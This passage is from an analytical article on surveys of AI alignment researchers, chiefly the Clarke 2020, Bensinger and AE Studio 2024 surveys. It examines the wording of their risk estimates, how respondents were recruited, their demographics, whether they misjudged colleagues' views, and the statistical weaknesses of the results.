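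Clarke also mentioned random noise. Chance can move an average when only 44 people answer, but 17 points is a lot. If both groups were random samples from the same population, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six points between their means (the standard error of the difference). The actual gap is almost three times as large, even though this estimate assumes that individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, a generous guess for answers between 0% and 100%. Neither group was a random sample, but if that explains the gap, the cause is how people came to be in each group rather than chance.

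### Did respondents understand the questions differently?

The two surveys were meant to ask about almost the same kind of disaster. Clarke and colleagues called it an "existential catastrophe" and defined the term. Bensinger avoided the term because people often confuse it with extinction, and asked instead about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. Clarke thought Bensinger's wording sounds more likely, even if the two mean the same thing. He also suspected that some of his respondents had skipped the definition and thought only of extinction. Both effects would lower the estimates in Clarke's 2020 survey.

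"Drastically" is also vague. A researcher might see a 15% chance that AI will destroy humanity and a further 20% chance that AI will leave it with a pleasant future worth 40% less than the best it could have had. Her answer would be 15% if only the first outcome counts and 35% if both do. In the discussion of his results, Bensinger said he would count the loss of even a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Readers objected that the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term only when most of that potential is lost. Bensinger had left the threshold open because he expected most AGI disasters to destroy nearly everything, but he agreed he would probably give a percentage if he ran the survey again.

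Respondents' comments show how much such choices matter. One person answered 50% to the second question, then added that the most plausible narrow reading would give about 15%. Interpretation alone changed this person's answer by 35 points, twice the gap between the two surveys' means. Another answered 56% but said that a literal reading would lower it to 38%, because the people who deploy an AI may have bad intentions, in which case the future might be better if the AI ignored them. A third said that "drastically less" could describe either a ruined world or a splendid one that might have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two.

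Neither team resolved another ambiguity. Some people estimate a probability from their own reasoning, while others adjust the number towards the views of colleagues they respect. One forecaster in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* put his own answer to the first question at about 4% and said this took other people's views into account. A reader of the results suggested asking for both numbers and expected the adjusted ones to be closer together.

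Both teams had tried to find such problems in advance. About ten people had completed drafts of the 2020 questionnaire while thinking aloud on a call with the organisers, and four researchers, including Christiano and Rohin Shah, had commented on Bensinger's wording. Clarke later concluded that some concepts were too imprecise for numerical questions, because people can interpret them differently without anyone noticing and still give answers that look comparable.

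Wording can also change who answers. The research group AI Impacts once asked machine learning researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. About 20,000 people were invited to take the survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One of them, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, declined after reading the questions because he thought their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Bensinger's title, "Existential risk from AI", could have put off sceptics in the same way, although there were probably fewer of them among his recipients.

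### The list of answers and the person asking

Bensinger let respondents type any probability. Clarke and colleagues gave respondents a list of 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%, because they believed people handle very small probabilities badly without one. Fourteen options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. The middle option was 20%.

Bensinger argued that a list like this makes low answers look normal. Someone with a firm estimate of 60% would still choose it, but many respondents had only a vague sense of the risk. A person who might have typed "10%" in an empty box could see nine separate options from 1% to 9% and decide that 5% was sensible. The low options also came first, and Bensinger had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order made much difference. Offering more low options is reasonable, since going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies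 the risk by ten while going from 90% to 95% hardly changes it, but the extra options could still influence the answers.

Bensinger himself may have influenced the answers in the opposite direction. He was known to consider the risk high and had just argued the point in public. He warned that respondents who had followed the argument might have adjusted their numbers towards his or given answers they thought he would like. Some respondents also gave their names, so he could see how they had answered, though he removed the names before publishing the data.

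Respondents to the 2020 survey could have felt pressure to sound moderate. One of them later recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things for which he expected respected colleagues to say 10%, in case he made himself or the community look strange. He gave his real estimates anyway, but others may have lowered theirs. Bensinger had long suspected that pessimists keep quiet in public for this reason. A reader who kept a database of risk estimates replied that this could explain why public estimates were lower than anonymous ones, but not why one anonymous survey's estimates were so much lower than another's. Social pressure could explain that gap only if it was weaker in Bensinger's survey, which is possible because few people would worry about sounding too alarmed to someone at MIRI.

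### Which estimate should one quote?

The MIRI effect is the only explanation whose size can be estimated from the published data, and it probably accounts for between a quarter and a half of the gap in the means. Chance is unlikely to have produced most of the rest. The wording and the list of answers are the most plausible remaining causes, because the gap persists without MIRI and because respondents said their answers depended on how they read the question. But the two surveys differed in too many ways to separate these causes after the fact.

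Shah (2021), a safety researcher at DeepMind who had helped with Bensinger's wording, summarised the survey in his newsletter issue *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*. He called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite them as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. He was right, because a journalist who had found only the 2020 survey could have reported with equal justification that safety researchers put the risk at 10%, and one who had found only the later survey of Conjecture's staff could have reported 70%. Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, who were asked yet another question, gave a median of 25%.

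Some results were the same in both surveys. The mean was well above the median because a minority gave very high estimates, and the median was far too high for the typical respondent to have considered the danger negligible. Any more precise claim needs to quote the question, the time limit and the list of organisations alongside the number.

An organiser could have tested the effect of the answer format by sending the same question to everyone on a single list, with an empty box for half of them and the 33 options for the other half. Any large difference between the two halves would then have come from the format. Neither team did this, and when a reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results* asked whether more surveys would follow, Bensinger replied that his was a one-off.

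## Who answered the 2024 AE Studio survey of alignment researchers?

AE Studio let readers of an online post decide whether they were alignment researchers, whereas Clarke and Bensinger chose whom to ask. Roughly 125 people answered AE Studio's survey. Their answers are most of the available evidence on the age, gender and politics of people in the field, so it matters who they were and how they found the questionnaire.

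### How AE Studio recruited

On 3 February 2024, Berg launched the survey on the forum LessWrong with a post called *Survey for alignment researchers!* The post linked to an anonymous Google form and asked readers to share it with other alignment researchers. For each researcher who completed the form, the company promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation of their choice. Respondents could also ask for a report comparing their answers with the field's.

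AE Studio also surveyed people in effective altruism, recruiting them with a similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers both surveys, nearly all participants came from LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Berg and colleagues, who report only on the alignment survey, mention only LessWrong.

On 9 March AE Studio stopped making donations for new answers because its surveys had raised about $10,000, but the forms stayed open. In reply to a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, the company said it still wanted answers, had stopped the donations because of its budget, and would close the form once the analysis was complete.

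The survey was an open call, so it has no response rate. Counting visits to the post would not provide one, since many LessWrong readers don't work on alignment and people also shared the link outside the forum. One respondent wrote that he filled in the form after somebody promoted it in the Slack chat of AI Safety Camp, the programme for newcomers that had also led to the 2020 survey.

The post estimated that the survey would take 10 to 15 minutes. One reader timed herself at 30 minutes and guessed that skipping the optional text questions would have halved that. AE Studio replied that it had left those questions out of its estimate because it assumed that anyone short of time would skip them. It said most respondents took between 10 and 20 minutes.

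### Who counted as an alignment researcher?

A reader of the post asked whether "alignment researcher" included someone who had taken an introductory course or was in a training programme. AE Studio answered that the form had places to record such details, and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part.

The company used a stricter rule for the donations. A footnote in the joint write-up defines an eligible respondent as an alignment researcher with a current grant, although the donation record calls the same people "part- or full-time researchers". A salaried OpenAI employee would meet the second description but not, strictly speaking, the first. In the other survey, respondents were eligible if they worked more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. A volunteer who didn't meet this threshold asked whether the company wanted her answers, and AE Studio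 told her it would neither exclude nor discount them. It seems to have done the same in the alignment survey, because the sample is larger than the number of donations.

The donation record lists 93 eligible respondents, whose answers each brought a $40 donation, for a total of $3,720. The company said in a comment that the whole sample was 124 people. The other 31 brought no donation, either because they weren't eligible or because they answered after 9 March. The company also reported that about 80% of the sample had some form of funding for their work. The roughly 25 people without funding probably make up most of the 31.

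### Why did so many choose AI Safety Camp?

Of the 93 eligible respondents, 37 gave their $40 to AI Safety Camp and 26 to MATS, a programme that pairs trainee researchers with experienced mentors. The other 30 chose FAR AI (11), the Center for AI Safety (8), the Future of Humanity Institute (6) or Catalyze Impact (5). About two thirds of the donations went to the two programmes that train newcomers, so many respondents may have been newcomers themselves.

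The respondent who had come through the Slack chat thought that people like him might have skewed the sample, since AI Safety Camp was the most popular choice. He wrote in a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that the camp's shortage of money at the time had strongly motivated him to fill in the form. He wasn't sure that he had done enough alignment research to count as a researcher.

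AE Studio replied that the camp had publicly said it needed funding, which would make it an attractive choice for anyone, and that only 7 of the 124 respondents had reported being involved with it. Even if all seven chose the camp, at least 30 other people did too. Some of them may have attended in the past, but a senior researcher who had never attended could also have decided that $40 would do the most good at an organisation in danger of closing. The donations are therefore weak evidence about respondents' careers. They are slightly better evidence about how respondents were recruited, because people in a chat who want to save their programme are likely to volunteer for a survey that lets each respondent give it $40.

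The same respondent also used the company's analysis tool and found that about 75% of the people who had never published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 55% of those who had. He asked which group the analysis should rely on. AE Studio did not choose between them, but said that both figures were interesting and that it had released the tool so that readers could filter the sample as they liked.

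### Age, gender, politics and experience

The *alignment survey dashboard* repository contains the anonymised answers to both surveys and the code for the tool. The write-ups mostly give rounded percentages, so head counts calculated from them are approximate.

| | Alignment survey (about 125 people) | Effective altruism survey (about 250 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 84% | 60% |
| Men per woman | Almost 9 | About 2 |
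| Age | Majority under 30 | Majority over 30 |
| Politically progressive to some extent | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Two or more years of involvement | About 40% | About 65% |
| Lead or help to lead an alignment organisation | 18% | Not applicable |

The two figures on gender, 84% male and almost nine men for every woman, can both be right if some respondents were neither men nor women or preferred not to say. In a sample of 124, 84% is about 104 men. At that ratio there would be about 12 women, which leaves about eight people.

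Just over 40% of the alignment respondents called themselves neither progressive nor conservative. Many wrote in their own political label, and the company grouped these answers as "Other". Berg and colleagues worry that the near absence of conservatives could narrow the range of views in the field, particularly as more of its work involves policy.

Most respondents were new to alignment. About 75% had done alignment work for more than a year, but only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so about 60% had entered the field after early 2022. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers and reached a much more experienced group.

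About 22 respondents (18%) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. It would be surprising if nearly one in five people in the field ran a sizeable organisation, so either leaders were unusually keen to answer or many of the organisations were very small.

Respondents could name their employer if they wished. The published list has 25 entries but at most 24 organisations, because AI Safety Camp appears twice, once under its full name and once as "AISC". The list includes the companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the universities Carnegie Mellon and Dalhousie, and the Future of Humanity Institute. It also includes well-known safety organisations such as Redwood Research, FAR AI, Apart Research and METR, which tests what AI models can do. Two other entries, MATS and the Astra Fellowship, train or support people entering the field. Some organisations on the list are small or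 little known, such as aintelope, Formalizing Boundaries and AI Standards Lab. Google DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI are missing. Perhaps nobody there took the survey, or those who did left the question blank.

### What the write-ups leave out

A reader of the joint write-up asked about geographic and cultural diversity. She thought that people from different cultures might have different priorities, and that international policy would have a better chance if researchers could anticipate other countries' reactions. AE Studio replied that it had asked about geography "to some extent" but had left the results out. It then posted a comparison of respondents in urban or semi-urban areas with those in suburban to remote areas, which does not show what countries they lived in.

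Neither write-up reports respondents' country, ethnicity, level of education or academic discipline. The questionnaire asked whether alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar, but the answers don't show what respondents themselves had studied. In the free-text answers, people described the typical alignment researcher as someone with a scientific or technical background. That is probably accurate, but it doesn't show what share of the sample had such a background. The survey by Bo and colleagues is a better source on education and on the regions where safety researchers work, although it covers a broader field.

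Most of the well-known employers listed are American, but Dalhousie is in Canada and EffiSciences is French. The list doesn't show how international the sample was, because it doesn't give the number of respondents at each organisation and people can work remotely.

### Were the respondents really part of the field?

The most serious criticism came from a reader who had started the questionnaire and given up. He found it long, disliked some of the wording and had no interest in several of the compulsory questions. He also doubted that researchers would answer, or answer candidly, a survey from a for-profit company that was new to the field and that most of them had probably never heard of. He suspected that those who finished valued their time less and were less involved in alignment. He thought they were likely to be junior and often not fully employed as researchers, and that the "leaders"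 among them might be running small, informal organisations with little money. He still considered them a useful group to survey, but not the one most people picture when they read "alignment researchers". He called all of this speculation and said he could be wrong.

AE Studio responded by citing the list of employers, the 80% who had funding and the 75% with more than a year of experience. It said this was basically the population it had meant to sample. It also disputed the point about the value of people's time, arguing that a $40 donation for 15 minutes of work comes to $160 an hour, about what someone earning $330,000 a year makes. It reasoned that anyone who would have given money to charity anyway should have found the survey worth the time.

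The calculation assumes the survey took 15 minutes. For the reader who needed half an hour, the rate was $80 an hour. More importantly, the calculation shows only that busy people had a reason to take part, and many people don't fill in a form even when they have a good reason to. The critic must have seen the offer, but he still stopped halfway through.

The list of employers shows that the survey reached more than hobbyists, but not how many respondents were established researchers. AE Studio could have published the same list if one person had answered from each of the 24 organisations and the other 100 respondents had been students working on alignment in their spare time. The funding figure rules out anything that extreme, but "funding of some form" could mean a permanent salary at Anthropic or a small stipend for a few months of training. And although 75% of respondents had more than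 a year of experience, only 40% had at least two years.

The critic was therefore right that the respondents were mostly young and new to the field. But they may not have been younger or newer than alignment researchers in general, because even a perfect sample of a fast-growing field would include many people with little experience. Checking this would require comparing the respondents with a list of everyone in the field, which AE Studio did not have.

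AE Studio also defended its sample by reporting that its key results did not change significantly when it excluded various groups of respondents. This is reassuring about the people who answered, but it can't show what researchers who didn't take the survey would have said. It is also a weak test for small groups, because a difference has to be larger to count as significant when fewer people are compared.

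The survey also asked people to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, and more than 70% were very willing to wait. Berg and colleagues took this as further evidence that the respondents were who they claimed to be, since people who worry about the long-term future ought to be patient. But the respondents from effective altruism, who by definition did no technical alignment work, were just as patient. The result therefore fits people who share the field's general outlook, whether or not they do research in it.

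A more useful check was a question in both surveys about how involved respondents were in alignment. AE Studio reported that the two groups' answers differed greatly, so it had at least not surveyed the same people twice.

### Are newcomers to the field less male?

After the results came out, MATS compared them with its own records. The shares of women in this table exclude people who were neither men nor women or who did not give their gender.

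| Group | Men per woman | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| AE Studio's alignment respondents | Almost 9 | About 10% |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
| MATS trainees, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| AE Studio's effective altruism respondents | About 2 | About 33% |

MATS thought these figures indicated a large recent change in who was entering the field. It asked AE Studio whether its more experienced survey respondents were more likely to be men.

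AE Studio saw no major differences overall. When it divided the sample at six months of experience, however, the ratio was about five men per woman. The ratio was about eight when it divided the sample at one year, and still about nine at every other dividing line. AE Studio suggested that the change MATS described might be too recent to show up fully in the survey.

The reply doesn't make clear which side of each experience cutoff has the lower ratio of men to women, but given the other published figures, the five-to-one ratio at six months can only plausibly describe the newcomers. About 93 respondents had more than a year of experience, so at least that many had more than six months. Even after leaving out the eight or so people who were neither men nor women or did not say, a five-to-one ratio in that group would mean at least 14 women, and the whole sample had only about 12. The eight-to-one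 ratio presumably also describes the less experienced side of its cutoff.

On this reading, newcomers were less male, as MATS expected, but the evidence is based on very few people. About 31 respondents had a year of experience or less. At eight men per woman, three or four of them were women. This group includes the respondents with less than six months of experience, so at most three or four of those were women. There might have been 15 men and three women, for example. If one of these women had been a man, the ratio would have been 16 to 2, or eight to one, the same as in the larger group.

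The MATS records are more informative, but they cover only one programme. Its applicants went from 4.6 men per woman to 2.6 between two consecutive rounds, which is very fast for a change in a whole field. MATS may simply have advertised in different places or offered different kinds of projects. Applicants also have to win a place, finish the programme and find a job before they count as researchers.

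Some of the women who applied to MATS may also have been planning to work on AI governance, which was outside the scope of AE Studio's survey of technical alignment researchers. MATS later analysed the research interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Women leaned most strongly towards governance, and men towards mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

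The table also bears on the dispute about junior respondents. If the survey had mostly attracted people like the MATS trainees, about 20% of the respondents, or roughly 23, should have been women. The actual number was 12, which is closer to the proportion among the mentors. This is slight evidence against the critic, although LessWrong's readers may be mostly men at every level of experience.

### Did men and women have different views?

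Berg and colleagues report that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. Women were also more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar subject. The organisers call these views "meaningfully different" and recommend that the field try to recruit more well-qualified women.

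The sample included only about 12 women, so a gap between women's and men's answers could be due to chance. Each woman accounts for more than eight percentage points of the women's result. For example, more than 55% of all respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. If 55% of both male and female alignment researchers held this view, there would still be about a 30% chance that eight or more women in a random group of 12 would agree. Eight out of 12 is 67%, which would look like a 12-point gap between women and men.

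The organisers described the whole project as exploratory and asked for follow-up studies with a narrower scope. That caution applies especially to comparisons between men and women, because a questionnaire with many items allows many such comparisons, and a few will show a gap by chance.

Even a real gap between women's and men's answers might have little to do with gender. If women were more common among the newest respondents, the gap could partly reflect experience. It could also reflect academic background, since people with humanities degrees may be less likely to think that alignment researchers need a physics degree. MATS suggested a similar explanation for women's interest in governance, noting that women made up about 60% of people in the humanities, while men made up about 80% of those in software engineering and physics. An analyst would have to compare men and women with the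 same background and experience, and 12 women are far too few for that.

Data on applicants to MATS gives some independent support for the difference between men and women over control and coexistence. Among the 719 applicants, women were more interested than men in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. MATS thought this seemed to match the survey result. The applicant group was much larger than the survey sample, with perhaps 200 women if the ratio from summer 2024 also held for the following round. But applicants may want to work on cooperation without believing that alignment is about coexistence, and they may also choose a research area for its mentors or jobs.

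Some readers treated the finding as established. The reader who asked about cultural diversity cited women's greater interest in coexistence as an example of how background might shape priorities. She may be right, but the survey provides little evidence for it. The case for recruiting more women doesn't depend on the finding, since a field with nine men for every woman is probably missing capable researchers even if men and women hold the same views.

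## What did those alignment researchers believe, and did they judge their colleagues correctly?

AE Studio had its respondents rate many of its statements about alignment twice on a five-point Likert scale, first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes X". For example, someone could disagree that AGI would arrive within five years but agree that the community believed it would. Berg and colleagues wanted to find out what researchers thought and how well they knew one another's opinions.

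### Opinions in early 2024

Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, or that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues inferred that the field should pursue additional, neglected approaches, which is what AE Studio does. The answers are equally consistent with other conclusions. For example, a respondent could think that the existing approaches are the right ones but that the field has too little time or money to finish the work.

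More than 60% of respondents supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A reader of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* objected that this asked about two things but allowed only one answer. Someone who wanted every company to stop training new models for two years would agree, and so would someone who wanted them to work at half speed. AE Studio replied that it had meant to find out whether researchers accepted the rapid pace of progress, and that the combined wording was good enough for this. It agreed that the wording was unsuitable for separating support for a full pause from support for a slowdown.

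Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, by early 2029. They gave similar answers to a similar statement about superintelligent AI. Berg and colleagues do not define AGI, and they write that most respondents did not "actively expect" it, which could include people who answered neutrally. Respondents who disagreed could still have been quite worried. Someone who saw a 40% chance of AGI by 2029 could reasonably have chosen "somewhat disagree".

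Respondents generally disagreed with two statements about capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. One was that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities, and the other was that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive goals. Berg and colleagues suggest that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work would hardly speed them up. A simpler explanation is the wording, because almost any useful discovery about AI has some probability of making AI more capable. A researcher who would refuse to work on a project with a 30% chance of doing so could still reject a complete ban. Two respondents told the company they found these questions unclear.

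Respondents also rated research directions, which the company had grouped using an existing overview of the field. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave) and interpretability. Practical work on current kinds of models, such as removing deception or making their goals more robust, came next. Respondents were less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve the alignment problem, and least enthusiastic about theory, including provably safe designs. MATS, the training programme, reported in a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors had similar preferences.

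Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. They may be right, but ratings of how promising a direction is don't show the reasons behind them. They disclose that their own work would probably count as theory, the least popular group, and warn against concluding that everyone should abandon theory.

More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. In free-text answers, people suggested disciplines including cognitive psychology, neuroscience, law and philosophy, but AE Studio found few practical proposals for involving them. One respondent complained that the computer scientists who dominate the field "don't know much about human nature".

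The company used a language model to summarise the free-text answers, because there were many of them and its own staff held strong views on the questions. Berg and colleagues used this summary to describe a poorly coordinated field whose members consider it small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. These questions were optional, and the summary does not show how many of the 125 respondents shared any particular complaint.

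### Predictions about colleagues

The second set of answers surprised the organisers most. Respondents' predictions differed from their own opinions on most of the topics the company highlighted. The main exception was research directions.

| Topic | Respondents' own answers | Their predictions for the community |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community expects it |
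| Alignment and capabilities research | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |
| A more multidisciplinary field | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| The one quality that makes a person most effective | Fewer chose high intelligence | More chose high intelligence |
| Research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |

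The hope for progress is consistent with the earlier answer that research was not on track, because a researcher may expect the field to learn a great deal by the time AGI arrives without solving the central problem.

The company's website says that alignment researchers overestimated the perceived importance of intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the joint write-up, reports that factor for the effective altruism respondents and says the effect was less dramatic among alignment researchers. The figure on the website therefore seems to come from the effective altruism survey.

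### Were the predictions wrong?

Berg and colleagues conclude that the community "significantly mispredicts its own views". But researchers' opinions can differ a great deal from their predictions of the community's average opinion without anybody being mistaken. If researchers disagree but all know that average exactly, their opinions will vary while their predictions will all be the same.

Suppose 100 researchers rate the statement "Our field should be more multidisciplinary". Sixty somewhat agree, 20 somewhat disagree and 20 strongly disagree, which gives a mean of 3, the neutral answer. All 100 know the mean, so they all predict "neutral" for the community.

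| Answer | Own opinion | Prediction for the community |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (1) | 20 | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree (2) | 20 | 0 |
| Neutral (3) | 0 | 100 |
| Somewhat agree (4) | 60 | 0 |
| Strongly agree (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |

Analysts often compare two sets of answers like these with the Mann–Whitney test, which AE Studio appears to have used for a similar comparison in its effective altruism survey. The test pairs every answer in one set with every answer in the other and counts how often the first is higher. Here the opinion is higher than the prediction in 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs. If the two sets did not differ, we would expect about 5,000. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, is about 0.008, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. An analyst could then report that 60% of researchers agree with the statement while wrongly believing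 that their colleagues are lukewarm, even though all 100 predicted the average correctly.

Respondents had to guess whether "the community as a whole" meant the average or the majority, since it could mean either. If it meant the majority, they should have predicted "somewhat agree", which was the majority opinion. Berg and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a future tool could let people predict the full distribution of answers, so that differences in interpretation would matter less.

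This objection undermines the finding about a multidisciplinary field, which, like the example, combines a modest majority in favour with predictions near the middle. The finding about optimism is also doubtful. Respondents were more hopeful than they predicted, but their predictions that the community was "not particularly hopeful" could have been close to neutral.

The findings on timelines and capabilities are stronger, because predictions leaned the opposite way from opinions. Averaging pulls predictions towards the middle, but it can push them past the middle only if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. For capabilities in particular, Berg and colleagues report that opinions leaned fairly strongly one way, so a real misjudgement is the better explanation. They call the mispredictions a false consensus effect, which usually means that people overestimate how many others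 agree with them. On timelines, though, many respondents who did not expect AGI soon must have thought their colleagues did, which is the opposite mistake.

The question about intelligence has a different problem, because respondents had to choose a single quality. Suppose 40% choose intelligence as the most important quality, 30% choose work ethic and 30% choose the ability to collaborate. If everyone knew these figures, 100% would predict that the community would choose intelligence, while only 40% would choose it themselves. This would look like an overestimate by a factor of 2.5, even though everyone had perfect knowledge. The result would show a misjudgement only if another quality was actually more popular. Based on the result, Berg and colleagues advise people who hire or fund researchers not to treat intelligence as the ultimate criterion. That may be good advice, but this kind of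 ratio provides little support for it.

### Which community did they have in mind?

Respondents predicted the views of the alignment research community, but the company compared their predictions with the views of the roughly 125 people who answered. If those people differed from the wider field, accurate predictions would look wrong. Most respondents had been involved for less than two years. When asked about "the community", they may have thought of well-known researchers whose work they read, and those researchers may have expected AGI sooner than the respondents did.

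Something like this may have happened in the company's other survey. Respondents from effective altruism predicted that their movement would consider AI risk and other existential risks the most promising causes, but they rated global health and animal welfare higher themselves. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher involved in a much larger survey of the movement questioned this result. In that survey, people who worked at the movement's organisations or directly on its causes gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. There were more than 500 people in the first group and 800 in the second.

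AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different questions, since a respondent can call every cause promising but can't make every cause a top priority. It also pointed out that its respondents' predictions were closer to the larger survey's results than their own opinions were. The company offered this as a check on its finding, but it also suggests that the respondents may have known their movement quite well and been untypical of it. No comparable survey of alignment researchers exists to show whether the same is true of them.

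Accurate predictions are also ambiguous, because the distribution of predictions would match the distribution of opinions perfectly if all respondents assumed that everyone shared their own taste in research directions. If the minority who favoured theory still predicted that the community would rank it last, they knew something about their colleagues' preferences. An analyst should be able to check this using the anonymised answers in *alignment survey dashboard*. They could also score each prediction by its distance from the group's actual average, instead of comparing the two distributions.

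Researchers plausibly misjudge one another's views. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that when its organisers talked to people about where the alignment community stood, they heard very different intuitions, which cannot all be right.

The paired design also makes the results easy to misquote. A reader who looked at the wrong set of answers could report that alignment researchers expected AGI by 2029, when most of them said they did not. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar mix-up in a survey of AI experts. The organisers asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, but their report presented the answers as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

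### Personality and moral values

The questionnaire also included items from standard psychological scales, which the company hoped would help explain why the field neglects some lines of research. The largest set measured the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (roughly, cooperativeness and compassion) and neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotions).

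Alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on four of the Big Five personality traits. The difference was largest for neuroticism, followed by openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. They scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but the difference was not significant. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotions may draw people to AI safety and discourage them from bold research. Fewer than 15% of the alignment researchers showed a strong taste for risk on a separate scale.

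The figures for the general population came from the paper that had validated the personality scales, so the two groups probably differed in much more than their profession. A better comparison would be with other people in their twenties who have technical backgrounds and read LessWrong. Self-selection may also matter, since conscientious people are more likely to finish a long voluntary questionnaire. One reader, a self-described introvert, was surprised by the extraversion result and had expected the opposite from a community that communicates so much in writing. Getting into the field had meant constantly approaching strangers, so the reader wondered whether it selects for sociable people.

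The company also measured three moral values. *Traditionalism* covers respect for authority and custom, *compassion* covers care and fairness, and *liberty* covers personal freedom and resistance to government control. Respondents scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their liberty scores were roughly bell-shaped, leaning slightly towards liberty.

According to AE Studio, the respondents from effective altruism valued compassion significantly more than the alignment researchers did, while the alignment researchers valued liberty significantly more. For liberty, the company reports a Mann–Whitney count of 16,035 with a p-value of almost zero, which doesn't fit the full sample. The 250 respondents from effective altruism and 124 alignment researchers make 31,000 pairs, so the count would be about 15,500 if the groups did not differ, and 16,035 is well within the range of chance.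 Either only about 200 of the respondents from effective altruism completed those questions, which is possible and would make the result highly significant, or there is a mistake in the figures.

### Can personality predict opinions about alignment?

Berg and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to infer respondents' opinions from their psychological scores. One tree might split people by liberty score, then by neuroticism, and then predict whether the people in each resulting group support a pause. The company reports that the predictions were significantly better than chance for various questions about alignment.

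Such a program can memorise the people it learns from, so its accuracy is informative only for people whose answers were not used to train it. "Better than chance" can also be a weak standard. If 62% of respondents support a pause, a program that always predicts "supports" is right 62% of the time without using any personality data. A program that was right 58% of the time would beat a coin toss but do worse than this fixed prediction.

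The liberty score was the most useful for predicting support for a pause, which Berg and colleagues consider sensible. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought the field's high liberty scores partly explained why so many alignment researchers did not support a pause, but AE Studio pointed out that most of its respondents did support one. A score's importance to the program doesn't show whether people who value liberty favour or oppose a pause, and one score will rank first even if none of them predicts much. The respondents' self-control score was the most useful for predicting how promising they considered research on controlling AI. The company found this intriguing, but it could easily be a coincidence.

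Some correlations between traits and opinions in a survey of this kind are likely to be coincidences. The write-ups mention at least 12 psychological traits and about 15 opinions, which makes about 180 possible pairs. If no trait were related to any opinion, we would still expect about nine pairs to show a "significant" relationship at the usual threshold of 0.05.

For example, respondents who were less willing to wait for a larger sum of money were more likely to support theoretical work. Berg and colleagues suggest that such people may feel less urgency about alignment and therefore be more open to research without immediate uses. The correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a p-value of 0.03. Impatience therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory, although they call the correlation moderate. Among 180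 unrelated pairs, five or six would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance. With a strict correction for 180 tests, a correlation in a sample of this size would need to be about 0.32 to be statistically significant.

The company also found a "pocket" of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organisations, but the same caution applies because the sample included only about 22 leaders. The broad results are more reliable because they come from the whole group of 125. Chance is very unlikely to explain the group's low scores on traditionalism and high scores on compassion, although self-selection might.

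### "Fewer than one in ten"

AE Studio later used the survey to promote its own research. It wrote on an older version of its alignment site that it had surveyed "top alignment researchers" and that fewer than one in ten believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. In a March 2026 copy of the page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio*, the words "one in ten" link to the 2024 results.

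AE Studio opened the survey to anyone associated with alignment, so the way it found respondents gives no basis for calling them "top" researchers. Most of those who answered were new to the field.

The claim also differs from the survey question, which asked respondents to rate whether alignment research was "on track" to solve alignment. A researcher might think that current methods will fail but the field is on track to find better ones, or that the methods would work but companies won't use them in time. The one-in-ten figure is presumably the share who agreed that research was on track, about 12 people at most. The others did not all disagree, because the scale had a neutral option.

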